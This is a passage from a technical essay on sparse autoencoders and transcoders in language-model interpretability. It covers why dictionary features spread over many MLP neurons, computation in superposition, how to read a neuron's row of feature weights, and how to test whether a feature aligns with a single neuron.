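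| Neuron | Offset | Average while the feature is active | Shift | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.23 |

Neuron 4 is inactive whenever the feature is active, but its weight is negative because the decoder has to cancel the offset for that neuron. The Arabic feature's three largest weights in magnitude, all negative, may have arisen this way if those neurons are usually active but become inactive on Arabic text. The exact weights depend on the offset, which Bricken and colleagues initialized at the geometric median of the data (the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors) and then adjusted during training.

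Many small shifts can together make up most of a column's squared weight. Suppose that in a layer of 2,048 neurons, one neuron shifts by 0.8 and each of the others by 0.03. The squared shifts are 0.64 for the one neuron and 2,047 × 0.0009 ≈ 1.84 for the rest combined. The one neuron has only 26% of the squared weight, and the top ten have barely more, so the column would count as dense under Nanda's rule, even though one neuron responds about 27 times as strongly as any other.

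Some of these shifts may belong to other properties of the same text. When two features often occur together and both are in the dictionary, the factor E[ffᵀ]⁻¹ separates their contributions. When the dictionary has only one of them, the regression assigns part of the missing feature to the one it has. If d₁ and d₂ are the model's own directions for the two features, the fitted column is

d₁ + d₂ · E[f₁f₂] / E[f₁²]

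Suppose two features are each either off or on with strength 1. If feature 2 is on for 60% of the tokens where feature 1 is on, feature 1's column includes 0.6 of feature 2's direction. For example, Arabic text is also non-English, so a column for Arabic script will include neurons that respond to foreign languages in general, unless other features account for them.

Columns that share contexts in this way should overlap more than random directions do. A commenter on Nanda's post found this in Nanda's dictionary. Excluding the ultra-rare features, the cosine similarity between distinct features had a variance of about 0.002, four times the value for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The excess remained after the commenter removed the neuron-sparse features. The overlap could also arise because the model represents related features in similar directions. Bricken and colleagues favour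 a version of this explanation, in which features with similar effects on the output end up close together.

In a real SAE, feature activations change during training because the encoder and decoder train together. The L1 penalty also affects which features are active and how strongly. Bricken and colleagues used a practice that adds directly to the spread. When a feature had not been active for 12,500 training steps, they could replace its column with the activation vector of a poorly reconstructed token, scaled to length 1. The new column starts with weight on every neuron active on that token, for whatever reason, and only further training can remove the irrelevant weights.

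Comparing matched texts would show how much of a column comes from shared context. For the Arabic feature, one could measure each neuron's shift relative to text in other non-Latin scripts instead of the offset. Weights that disappeared would reflect the broader context, and those that remained would be more specific to Arabic.

### Computation across many neurons

The averaging account does not explain why the neurons shift, and the shifts may serve a function in the model. An MLP layer is useful because it is nonlinear. Linear steps alone cannot make new information available to a linear probe, because a probe p applied to Wx gives the same number as the probe Wᵀp applied to x. One might therefore expect the important features to be those that act strongly on individual neurons.

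In *Some additional SAE thoughts*, Hoagy Cunningham says that while working on early SAEs he was troubled that features spread over many neurons seem unable to take part in the nonlinear computation. Such a feature changes each neuron only slightly, and GELU is almost a straight line over a small enough range. He worked through an example with 100 neurons to see where this argument fails.

One feature in the example lies entirely on the first neuron. The other has a weight of 0.1 on all 100, so both directions have length 1. GELU(z) is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the input is a times the one-neuron feature, the output along the same direction is GELU(a). If it is a times the spread feature, each neuron receives only a/10, and the output along that feature's direction is

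100 × 0.1 × GELU(a/10) = 10 GELU(a/10)

For n neurons this is √n GELU(a/√n), which is approximately a/2 + 0.4a²/√n when a/√n is small. The quadratic term shrinks as n grows, while the linear term stays the same.

Making the input √n times as long solves the problem. Each neuron then receives a, and the output is √n GELU(a), the original curve at a larger scale. The factor in the informal argument was n, which is 100 in this example, but the correct factor is √n, or 10. The table gives the output for several values of a, and its last column shows the effect of making half the weights negative.

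| a | One neuron | 100 neurons, same length | 100 neurons, input 10 times as long | The same, with half the weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.05 | −0.84 | −0.46 | −10 |
| −1 | −0.16 | −0.46 | −1.59 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 8.41 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.16 | 19.54 | 10 |

With balanced signs the response is exactly linear, even for a long input. To see why, write GELU(z) as z/2 + h(z), where h(z) = z(Φ(z) − ½) has the same value for z and −z. If all weights have the same size and a fraction p of them are positive, the output is

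√n [a/2 + (2p − 1)h(a)]

The curved term cancels when half of the weights are positive (p = ½), and half of it remains when three quarters are. Cunningham therefore expects useful input directions to have mostly positive or mostly negative weights. This limits the number of usable features. A high-dimensional space has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, but most of them have nearly as many positive weights as negative ones.

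The limit holds only if the model uses the output along the same direction as the input. With balanced signs, the output along the all-positive direction is √n h(a), which is entirely curved. A model could compute something new from a balanced input by sending the result in a different direction, so the balance of signs in a feature's column isn't enough to tell whether the layer does anything nonlinear with the feature.

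Whether spreading a feature over n neurons makes its response more linear also depends on the nonlinearity. For a ReLU, √n ReLU(a/√n) equals ReLU(a), so a spread feature gets the same nonlinear response as it would on one neuron, without a longer vector, provided the other inputs to each neuron sum to zero. If those inputs put the neurons well above or below zero, a small shift doesn't cross zero and the response is linear.

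Lengthening the inputs also increases interference, because every other active feature then moves its neurons by a comparable amount. Cunningham tested this by varying how many of the 100 neurons each feature was spread over. He turned on one feature and a fixed number of others, varied the first feature's strength, and compared how well a straight line and a quadratic curve predicted its output. When the quadratic did little better than the line, interference had effectively removed the nonlinearity. Spreading each feature over more neurons allowed a larger total number of nearly perpendicular features, but fewer could be active at once before the nonlinearity was lost.

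Counting shows the same trade-off. If five other features are active and each is spread over 10 of 100 neurons, the average neuron receives input from 0.5 of them. If each is spread over 50, the average rises to 2.5. Cunningham chose his cutoffs for acceptable interference arbitrarily, so his exact numbers of features mean little beyond showing the trade-off.

Sharing neurons can let a layer compute far more than it otherwise could. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer that must compute the AND of every pair of m true-or-false inputs, only a few of which are true at a time. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With this method, a thousand inputs would need 499,500 neurons.

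Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, again with an offset of −1. To find the AND of two inputs, one averages the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each input connects to each neuron with probability 0.05. Each input connects to about 500 neurons, and two inputs share about 25. If inputs 1 and 2 are the only true ones, all 25 of their shared neurons have the value 1, so the average is 1. If inputs 1 and 3 are true instead, only the neurons among those 25 that also connect to input 3 become active, which is about 5% of them, so the average is about 0.05. These are typical values, and some sets of inputs will share more neurons by chance.

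To keep the worst errors below a tolerance ε, Hänni and colleagues need a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² for m inputs when the number of true inputs is bounded. This width grows very slowly with m in theory but is large in practice. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as √m.

In the example with 10,000 neurons, the column for the feature "1 and 2 are both true" would have about 25 roughly equal weights, and its top ten neurons would hold 40% of the squared weight. With 29 or more equal weights, the top ten would hold less than 35%, and the feature would fall into Nanda's dense class. So a dense feature in his census could have its weights on only a few dozen neurons, though its kurtosis would then be around 70, well above the random baseline.

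Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, store m on-off features along random directions in d dimensions and ask how large d must be for a set of threshold units to compute all the pairwise ANDs correctly. With k features active, the interference at each unit is about √(k/d), or 0.1 for 10 features in 1,000 dimensions. When k is very small compared with m, the width d must be between 2 and 16 times k log m, depending on the thresholds and how strictly errors are counted. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires as much extra width as squaring the number of stored ones, which fits Cunningham's trade-off. Random directions are neuron-dense and look the same after any rotation, so the result shows that dense features can support computation but doesn't explain why columns would favour particular neurons.

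Computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived the first lower bounds on the resources this computation needs. In their setting, a network that can compute every task in a family with N outputs needs on the order of N log N bits of parameters. A square layer with m neurons has m² weights, so m must be at least about √N. Storing N sparse values takes only about log N neurons. If N is a million, computing takes at least about 1,000 neurons and storing takes about 20, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

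These constructions show what a layer could do, but training may not produce them. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which 50 neurons have to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. An early study seemed to show that the network computed more functions than it had neurons, but a later one traced the advantage to an unintended linear term in the task. With that term removed and a squared-error loss, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the inputs shared neurons. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 inputs. When the experimenters moved one input's activation pattern to another input's neurons, the strongest output moved with it in every tested pair.

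Training can also produce shared neurons even when the task does not require them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 sparse features from a 64-dimensional projection. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the features had exactly one neuron of their own, and five had two. The loss was the same in both cases. Starting the neurons with a negative offset also steered training towards dedicated neurons.

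That network had twice as many neurons as features, whereas superposition involves more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues add that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to this task. Still, Jermyn and colleagues give a clear example of spread that depends on how training proceeded rather than on what the computation requires.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of any two inputs from a wide enough random layer, without any training. The readout uses the whole layer, giving every neuron a weight of the same size, positive if the two inputs push the neuron in the same direction and negative otherwise. Being able to read a concept from a dense direction is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute that concept, or that later layers use it.

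### Weight with no effect, and noise

In Nanda's model, at least 1,536 of the 2,048 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the output. These dimensions form the null space of the output matrix W_out, the set of vectors v with W_out v = 0. The proportion is the same in Bricken and colleagues' model.

Every column splits into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, with squared lengths that add up to 1. For a random direction, the null-space part's share of the squared length averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Nanda found that this share varied between features much more than chance would predict, in both his encoder and decoder vectors, and he took this as a sign that W_out favours some directions over others.

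A simple example suggests that the null space doesn't account for the spread, because removing null-space weight can make a column less concentrated. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its output is x₁ + x₂. The column (1, 0) uses only one neuron, but half of its squared weight is in the null space, because (1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½) and the second part has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (½, ½), which uses both neurons.

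In the full layer, too, if W_out has rank 512, the null-space share of a single neuron's direction averages exactly 75% over all 2,048 neurons. Features that coincide with single neurons can therefore have as much weight in the null space as random directions do, so the null-space share is weak evidence of whether a column is dense for a good reason.

The null space gives some freedom to choose sparser columns. A feature's effect on the output is a list of 512 numbers, and some combination of at most 512 neurons always produces it exactly, so the other three quarters of the weights could be zero. But such a column would describe neuron values that produce the feature's effect, and these need not be the values the model has when the feature is active.

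The null space is a clearer problem for the SAE's efficiency, since the usual loss weights errors there as heavily as errors elsewhere. Nanda proposed training on the MLP's output instead, which removes the problem. The SAE would have 512 numbers to reconstruct instead of 2,048, so it would be a quarter of the size and take a quarter of the computation to run. He guessed that the features would be much the same. In a later run on the outputs of a two-layer model, he found few ultra-rare features but some that were never active, though either the change of model or the change of location may explain this. Many later SAEs use the MLP's output, but their dictionaries have no neuron rows.

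Noise could also spread a feature's weights, and Nanda could not rule it out, but only a lot of noise would produce his census result. If a feature truly lies on ten neurons or fewer but its column has less than 35% of its squared weight on them, errors must make up the other 65% or more. The column's cosine similarity with the feature's true direction would then be at most about √0.35, or 0.59.

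Sampling error would be much smaller than this if training averaged over all the data. Nanda's features outside the ultra-rare group were each active on at least one in 10,000 of 2 billion tokens, or at least 200,000 tokens. Even if the other variation in the layer had 100 times the squared length of the feature's contribution, averaging over 200,000 tokens would leave a squared error of 100/200,000, or 0.05%, of that contribution's squared length. Under the same assumption, errors would make up 65% of the column's squared length only if the column reflected about 54 examples. However, Adam gives more weight to recent batches, and a feature active on one token in 10,000 appears an average of 0.4 times in a batch of 4,096 tokens. This plausibly adds some noise, but the amount depends on the learning rate.

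Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds directly tests how much of a feature's column is noise. If errors made up 65% of each column and were independent between runs, two SAEs' columns for the same feature would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.35. A higher similarity would mean less noise, or errors that both runs share.

Shabalin and Piotrowski propose a version of the noise explanation for transcoders, in which the learned directions are sparse combinations of neuron directions plus uninterpretable noise. They tested it by adding a loss term that pulls each feature towards a sparse combination of neuron directions. Features moved closer to their nearest neuron, and in many cases the other three neurons in the combination also had a relevant meaning. The evidence that those other neurons are relevant comes from reading examples, because the automated evaluations did not capture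 it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The rotation argument and the regression formula are mathematical facts about the usual SAE. They show that small shifts in many neurons are enough to produce dense columns, but not where the shifts come from or whether the model uses them.

Noise alone does not easily explain the measurements. Independent errors on every neuron would give most columns a kurtosis close to that of a random direction, unless the true feature kept a sizeable share of the weight. Such errors also would not make dense columns overlap more than they would by chance. Noise could still account for part of the weight in each column. The best evidence for distributed computation comes from proofs and toy networks. The experiments on the Arabic feature show that the column as a whole affects a language model's predictions, but Bricken and colleagues removed all 512 weights at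 once, so the effect could come mainly from the 27 large ones.

Removing the large and the small weights separately would be more informative. If removing the small ones didn't change the predictions, they would be noise or lie mostly in the null space. If it made the model worse specifically at Arabic, that would support distributed computation. If it made the model worse at foreign-language text in general, that would point to shared context. Reading the same weights by row shows polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues say that no one has measured how much each of the competing explanations for these neurons contributes in a trained model.

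## Reading one neuron across all features

An SAE can explain what an MLP layer passes on to the rest of the model without explaining the value of any one neuron. An early commenter on the paper by Bricken and colleagues raised this problem. For a given input, the SAE provides a short list of active features. Each has an understandable trigger and logit weights, and the layer's effect on the prediction is roughly the sum of their effects. But explaining why neuron 472 had a particular value on that input requires looking at the neuron's row. The commenter expected a typical row to be a long sum over features with no obvious connection to one another.

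The expectation was based on a single published column, the one for the Arabic-script feature. If every column in that dictionary had 27 weights of at least 0.1, as this one does, the table would contain 27 × 4,096 = 110,592 such weights, or 216 per neuron. The commenter thought it possible but unlikely that the rows would be tidier than this.

### Whether neurons need explaining

The commenter did not see this as a loss, because on their view the neuron values are an implementation detail. An MLP layer affects the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, so two sets of neuron values that produce the same vector have the same effect. For example, if we replace one ReLU neuron with two identical copies and give each copy half the original output weights, the layer computes the same function but has an extra neuron to explain.

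The criteria that Bricken and colleagues set for a good decomposition are compatible with this view, since none of them requires explaining a neuron's value. They want to be able to say when each feature is active, to find that its effects on later computation fit that description, and to have the features together account for a large part of what the layer does.

The argument is especially strong in a one-layer model, where the logits are nearly a linear function of the neuron values, so each feature amounts to a direction of change in the logits. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responds to the word "the", mainly in materials science writing. Its logit weights help explain this strange category, because they favour words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering". The layer uses this direction when such words are likely to come next, as they are in the many physics papers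 in the training data. We can explain the feature this way without mentioning neurons. In a deeper model, the logit weights cover only a feature's direct path to the logits, but later layers still receive nothing from the MLP except its output.

The case for explaining neurons concerns how the layer arrives at its output. Bricken and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid a network's hidden values by rewriting the network without them. In a one-layer model that has only attention, one can multiply the weight matrices together and describe how input tokens affect the output directly. A ReLU layer prevents this. Its output is

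y = W_out S(W_in r + c)

where r is the residual vector, W_in and c are the neurons' input weights and offsets, and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron above zero and a 0 for every other neuron. If S were fixed, the whole expression would be linear in r. But S depends on r, so the set of active neurons determines which linear function the layer applies.

Suppose a layer has one input r and two neurons, ReLU(r − 1) and ReLU(r − 3), and its output is their sum. Between r = 1 and r = 3 the output rises by 1 for each unit of r, and above 3 it rises by 2. With one input, we could find the bend at r = 3 by trying many values of r. A residual vector of 128 numbers has far too many possible values to try, but each neuron's input weights and offset still specify exactly where its bend lies.

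Someone who only wants to know what the layer contributed on a particular input can therefore ignore the neurons, but explaining how the layer computed its features, or predicting what it would do on an untried input, requires either the neurons or a good substitute for the layer, such as a transcoder. The commenter also conceded that the implementation affects training, since two networks that compute the same function can change differently with further training.

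### What the weights in a row measure

Every column has length 1, so its squared weights can be read as shares, but a row's length is not fixed. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, the squared entries add up to 4,096, so the mean squared row length across the 512 neurons is 8. This mean grows with the number of features, reaching 256 in the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which has 131,072 features, though the typical size of a single weight is still about 0.044. The number of large weights per neuron is therefore hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes.

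Dividing by the squared row length would turn the squared weights into shares, but it would still treat all features alike, and some are active thousands of times as often as others. Averaging over all tokens takes this into account. The mean square of feature i's contribution to neuron k is

D_ki² E[f_i²]

The table applies this to a made-up neuron with an offset of zero and four features. Each feature has an activation of 4 whenever it is active.

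| Feature | Weight | Share of tokens | Effect when active | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.05 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.0040 |
| Citations | 0.2 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.0064 |
| Recipes | −0.3 | 0.1% | −1.2 | 0.0014 |
| Chess notation | 0.5 | 0.01% | 2.0 | 0.0004 |

Chess notation has the largest weight, ten times that of dialogue. But dialogue is a thousand times as common, so its mean square is ten times that of chess notation. Ranking by mean square puts citations first and chess notation last.

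A person reading the neuron's 100 strongest examples would probably call it a chess neuron, even though chess accounts for only about 3% of the four features' combined mean square. If the features are active independently, about 100 tokens in a million involve chess notation. Without chess notation, the neuron's value can't exceed 1.0, so nearly all of the 100 strongest examples would be chess. The raw weight measures how strongly the neuron responds to a feature, while the mean square is a better guide to what moves the neuron most of the time.

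Mean squares can mislead too. A feature that is active on every token at the same strength acts like an offset. It can have a large mean square without explaining any of the variation in the neuron's value. Two features that are always active together at equal strength, with weights of 0.3 and −0.3, cancel exactly, but each has a sizeable mean square. Both problems disappear if we use covariances. Writing x̂_k for the SAE's reconstruction of neuron k,

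Var(x̂_k) = Σ_i D_ki Cov(f_i, x̂_k)

The terms add up exactly to the variance of the reconstruction. A constant feature contributes nothing, and neither does the cancelling pair if it is unrelated to the neuron's other features. Individual terms can be negative, so they are not quite shares of the variance.

Reading a neuron on a single token requires no averaging. A 2024 analysis of an SAE with 32,768 features found that about 30 were active on an average token, so less than 0.1% of the weights in a neuron's row apply to that token. Even a neuron-dense dictionary can therefore give a fairly short explanation of one neuron on one token.

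The explanation's length depends on whether a few terms dominate. If 29 of the 30 active features each change the neuron by about 0.05, with random signs, their combined effect is typically √29 × 0.05 ≈ 0.27. If the remaining feature contributes 1.5, it explains most of the value. If it contributes only 0.2, there is no short explanation. The list also changes from token to token, so a row can give a short explanation of each of a neuron's values without giving a short description of the neuron in general. The commenter's worry applies mainly to the general description.

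### Neuron 703

The same 2024 analysis looked for neurons that are prominent in many features. The language model had two layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The SAE covered the MLP neurons of the second layer. For each of the 32,768 features, the researcher found the neuron with the largest weight, then counted how often each neuron came first. Many neurons came first for only a handful of features, but neuron 703 came first for 475.

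We can roughly bound how unusual this is. Some columns had a kurtosis above 3,000, and a column's kurtosis can't exceed its number of entries, so the layer must have more than 3,000 neurons. The average neuron therefore came first for at most 11 features. But in a neuron-dense column, the neuron that comes first may hold only a small share of the squared weight and barely exceed the next one.

The researcher then labelled two groups of these features, using each feature's ten strongest examples. The first group was the roughly 100 features with the largest activations, and the second was another 50 that pointed most strongly towards neuron 703. The first group was fairly easy to label and included features for stories that open with "Once upon a time", for happy or excited sentences that end in an exclamation mark, and for verbs ending in "-ing". Little of these features' squared weight was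 on neuron 703. The second group was harder to label.

One possible reason is that when a polysemantic neuron dominates a feature's column, the SAE has not fully separated the feature from that neuron. If the feature's activation mostly follows the neuron's value, the feature will respond to much the same mixture of inputs.

The labelling was too informal to establish this. One person did all of it, knowing which group each feature belonged to, and reported an overall impression rather than scores. They did not compare these features with ones that point strongly at other neurons. The groups also differed in how strongly their features activated, which could affect how easy they are to label regardless of neuron 703's role. For part of the project, a bug fed the SAE activations from the first layer instead of the second, and the strongest examples sometimes still looked interpretable. Labels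 based on ten strong examples are therefore weak evidence that a feature means what it appears to mean.

The count of 475 may also reflect the neuron's scale more than its meaning. A column's weights largely reflect how far each neuron shifts when the feature is active, so a neuron whose values vary ten times as much as its neighbours' will tend to have larger weights in every column. Dividing each weight by its neuron's standard deviation would show whether neuron 703 is still exceptional after correcting for scale.

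### Finding neurons by weight and by correlation

Bricken and colleagues mostly used correlation over about 40 million examples, rather than weight, to look for a feature's closest neuron. The table lists the neurons they found.

| Feature | Method | Neuron | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | Correlation | 489 | A mixture of non-English languages, with a little Arabic |
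| Hebrew | Correlation | 489 | The same mixture |
| DNA sequences | Correlation | 67 | Mostly other text, with a tiny share of DNA |
| DNA sequences | Largest weight | 227 | No DNA among its strongest examples |
| Base64 | Correlation | 470 | Base64, code, HTML labels and parts of URLs |

The two methods can disagree because weights depend on a neuron's scale and correlations don't. For a feature that is unrelated to all the others, the weight is approximately the slope of a straight-line fit of the neuron's value to the feature's activation, and the correlation is

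correlation = weight × σ_f / σ_k

where σ_f and σ_k are the standard deviations of the feature and the neuron. Suppose σ_f is 0.5. A neuron with a weight of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 2 has a correlation of 0.1 with the feature, while a neuron with a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a correlation of 0.25. The first neuron has twice the weight, but the feature accounts for a much smaller part of its variation.

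Correlation can mislead too, because it picks up shared context. If a neuron responds to non-Latin scripts in general, and the dictionary has a separate feature for these, the Arabic feature could have a weight of zero on the neuron and still correlate with it. The covariance formula for the variance of x̂_k partly guards against both errors because it multiplies the weight by a covariance, so a feature contributes only if both are nonzero.

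The correlations that Bricken and colleagues report are low even for the best match in the layer. They are 0.18 between the base64 feature and neuron 470, and 0.1 between the Hebrew feature and neuron 489. The square of the correlation is the share of the neuron's variance that a linear function of the feature can predict, about 3% for base64 and 1% for Hebrew. If a neuron's value were the sum of N uncorrelated contributions of equal variance, its correlation with each would be 1/√N. By that standard, the base64 feature is like one of 31 equal contributors to neuron 470, and the Hebrew feature is like one of 100 to neuron 489.

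The neurons' output weights also suggest a mixture. Neuron 470 raises the logits of base64 tokens somewhat, but it raises those of other tokens, such as filename endings, more. The tokens that neuron 489 promotes most include Russian and Korean ones, while its weights on Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on average and sometimes negative. The Arabic feature clearly separates Arabic tokens from the rest.

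Neuron 489's mixture makes sense. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are well suited to sharing a neuron because they are essentially mutually exclusive. A passage in Arabic is seldom also in Korean, so the two features rarely interfere in the shared neuron, and other neurons can indicate which language is present.

Looking at one feature at a time can understate how closely a neuron is related to a concept. At least four features in this dictionary help represent Arabic and related scripts. When the main one misses the Arabic definite article "al-", another fires instead. Some Arabic characters take two tokens, and the main feature typically fires only on the second, while a third feature fires on the first. To measure how much neuron 489 responds to Arabic script, we would have to add the contributions of all these features on each token before computing a correlation.

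### Splitting a polysemantic neuron into groups of features

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used groups of related features to measure how polysemantic individual neurons are. They took public SAEs with 32,768 features each for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini had written a short description of each feature, and a text-embedding model turned each description into a vector. They then merged features with similar descriptions into groups, using a cosine similarity of 0.4 as the cutoff for the neuron study.

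Merging features matters because a larger SAE tends to divide a concept more finely. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. A neuron that simply responded to "the" could have large weights from many of them, and counting each feature separately would make it look extremely polysemantic. With suitable grouping, they would count as one behaviour or a few.

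For each neuron, Gong and colleagues counted the groups connected to it with a weight above 0.2. More than a third of the neurons with any such connection were linked to only one or two groups. Others were linked to dozens, and a few "super-neurons" had more than 500 links. Polysemanticity is very unevenly distributed across neurons in these models, which is consistent with neuron 703's 475 features.

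A neuron linked to one or two groups isn't necessarily simple, because a cutoff of 0.2 discards most of a typical row. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so a dictionary with 32,768 unit-length columns would have a mean squared row length of about 10.7. If a neuron's row had that squared length and only two weights above the cutoff, both 0.3, those two would make up less than 2% of the row's squared weight (0.18/10.7). The cutoff also ignores how often features are active. In the four-feature example, it would keep chess notation and drop dialogue.

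It is also somewhat unclear which units the counts describe. Gong and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of the space in which an SAE works, and their SAEs cover all the main parts of each layer, so some of their neurons may be coordinates of the residual stream or of an MLP's output. The super-neurons in particular could be unusual residual-stream coordinates of the kind that the Adam optimiser seems to produce, which would make them different from polysemantic MLP neurons.

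Another method starts from the neuron's inputs and doesn't require an SAE. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) multiplied each number in the vector entering the MLP layer by the neuron's input weight for that number. The sum of these products and the neuron's offset is the value that goes into the nonlinearity. Foote kept the products separate and used them to describe why the neuron fired on a particular token. Tokens with similar products presumably activate the neuron for similar reasons, so the method groups a neuron's examples by the cosine similarity of their products.

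Foote applied this to GPT-2 Small with 10,000 input texts, collecting for each neuron up to 100 examples that brought it to at least 75% of its maximum activation. One neuron's examples formed six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. For another neuron, examples of a common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1, so a person reading a handful of examples would probably have missed the rare one. Multiplying the layer's input vectors by the neuron's weights made the groups clearer. Across all neurons, the median distance within groups fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

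One drawback is that the products depend on the residual stream's coordinates, which are at least partly arbitrary. For example, if a neuron has input weights (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the products (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are perpendicular, so the method puts the inputs in separate groups. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the weights to (1.41, 0) and the inputs to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Both sets of products are then (1, 0), so the method puts the inputs in the same group, even though the neuron's response to each has not changed.

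The 75% cutoff is another limitation. For the made-up neuron in the table, every example above the cutoff would involve chess notation, so the method would miss dialogue, citations and recipes. A dictionary row covers the whole range of activation and doesn't depend on the residual stream's coordinates, but it depends on how well the SAE was trained and how finely the SAE divides concepts.

### What a row leaves out

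A row shows which features share a neuron, which no single column can show, so it is useful to anyone who plans to change the neuron's value. The Arabic feature's column can show that the feature uses neuron 489, but only the neuron's row can show that changing it may also affect Hebrew, Korean and Russian. Gong and colleagues found that changing neurons linked to more groups generally shifted the model's output further towards the tokens associated with those groups. Amplifying the super-neurons had very large effects, but switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer links. This may be partly because switching a neuron off can remove only the activity it has on a given input, while amplification has no such limit.

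The features in a row can't have caused the neuron to fire, because the model computes the neuron values first and the SAE then computes the feature activations from them. In the extreme case, a feature's encoder copies neuron k and its column has a single weight of 1 on that neuron, so the row only restates the neuron's value. Less extreme cases are more informative because a feature combines evidence from many neurons.

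A row also doesn't show why a ReLU neuron is off. Input sums of −0.1 and −5 both give zero, although in the first case a slight change could switch the neuron on. The SAE receives only the zero, so the row can't show how close the neuron was to firing. The decoder may even need several terms that cancel each other to reproduce the zero, which makes the row more complicated than the actual cause, that the input was below the threshold.

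An SAE trained on the residual stream just before the MLP layer avoids both problems. Suppose it approximates the residual vector as r ≈ b′ + Σ_i d′_i f′_i, where d′_i is the direction of its feature i. If w_k is the vector of neuron k's input weights and c_k is its offset, the value going into the nonlinearity is approximately

w_k · b′ + c_k + Σ_i (w_k · d′_i) f′_i

This sum also gives each feature a weight on the neuron, but these features describe the neuron's input, and a negative total shows how far the neuron is from firing. The formula leaves out the normalisation that many models apply before the MLP, which rescales the residual vector by a different amount on each token. The weights also describe a different dictionary, so unlike a row of D, they don't show how the MLP's own features combine.

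Even as a description, a row is only as accurate as the SAE's reconstruction of that neuron. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron values with the output of their 4,096-feature SAE, the model kept 79% of the MLP layer's improvement to its predictions, and it kept 94.5% with their largest dictionary. These figures are for the whole layer, and the SAE may reconstruct individual neurons considerably worse. Its loss adds up squared errors over all neurons, so a neuron whose values vary little contributes little to the loss even if the SAE reconstructs it badly. It is therefore worth checking how much of a neuron's variance the reconstruction captures before reading its row.

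## Features that coincide with a single neuron

When a dictionary's rows are neurons, a feature that coincides with one neuron is easy to spot because nearly all the weight in its column is in one row. Transcoders and SAEs trained on the MLP layer's output have no neuron rows, so researchers compare directions to find out whether a feature matches a neuron.

### Input and output directions

Each neuron in a plain MLP layer has two weight vectors, each with as many entries as the residual vector. Its input direction is its row of the input matrix W_in, and the dot product of this row with the residual vector r determines how strongly the neuron fires. Its output direction is its column of the output matrix W_out. The neuron adds this column, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

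A transcoder's features have the same two parts. From the residual vector r entering the layer, a transcoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e r + b_e)

y ≈ b_d + Vf

where y is the layer's output. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation while keeping most feature activations at zero. These formulas have the same form as the MLP layer itself, with features in place of neurons. The main differences are that a transcoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, and that only a few dozen are active on a typical token. Many transcoders enforce this with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activations and zeroes the rest, or with a JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a learned threshold.

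We test whether a feature is aligned with a neuron by computing the cosine similarity between the feature's encoder row and the neuron's input direction, and between its decoder column and the neuron's output direction. If both are high, the feature is neuron-aligned. An SAE trained on the layer's output reconstructs its own input, so we must compare both the encoder row and the decoder column with the neuron's output direction.

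Gated neurons, whose value is σ(g)·u, need an extra step because g and u are the dot products of r with two different input vectors, w_gate and w_up. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the value is close to

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

The first term is larger when u is positive, and the second is larger when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore use w_gate + w_up as the input direction for positive values. For negative values, they use the difference of the two vectors and reverse the output direction. In three layers of Gemma 3 4B, when neurons activated strongly, the direction they were most sensitive to roughly matched these predictions.

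A high cosine similarity is very unlikely to arise by chance. Gemma 3 4B has a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide and 10,240 neurons per layer, each with two input directions. If these 20,480 directions were random, a random vector's similarity to the closest one would be about 0.08. Shabalin and Piotrowski set their threshold at 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Even at a similarity of 0.7, about half of the feature's squared length lies in other directions. If a gated neuron's two input vectors were perpendicular and equally long, a feature that responded only to the gate would have a similarity of 0.71 with both and would just pass the 0.7 threshold.

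### Sparsified neurons compared with transcoders

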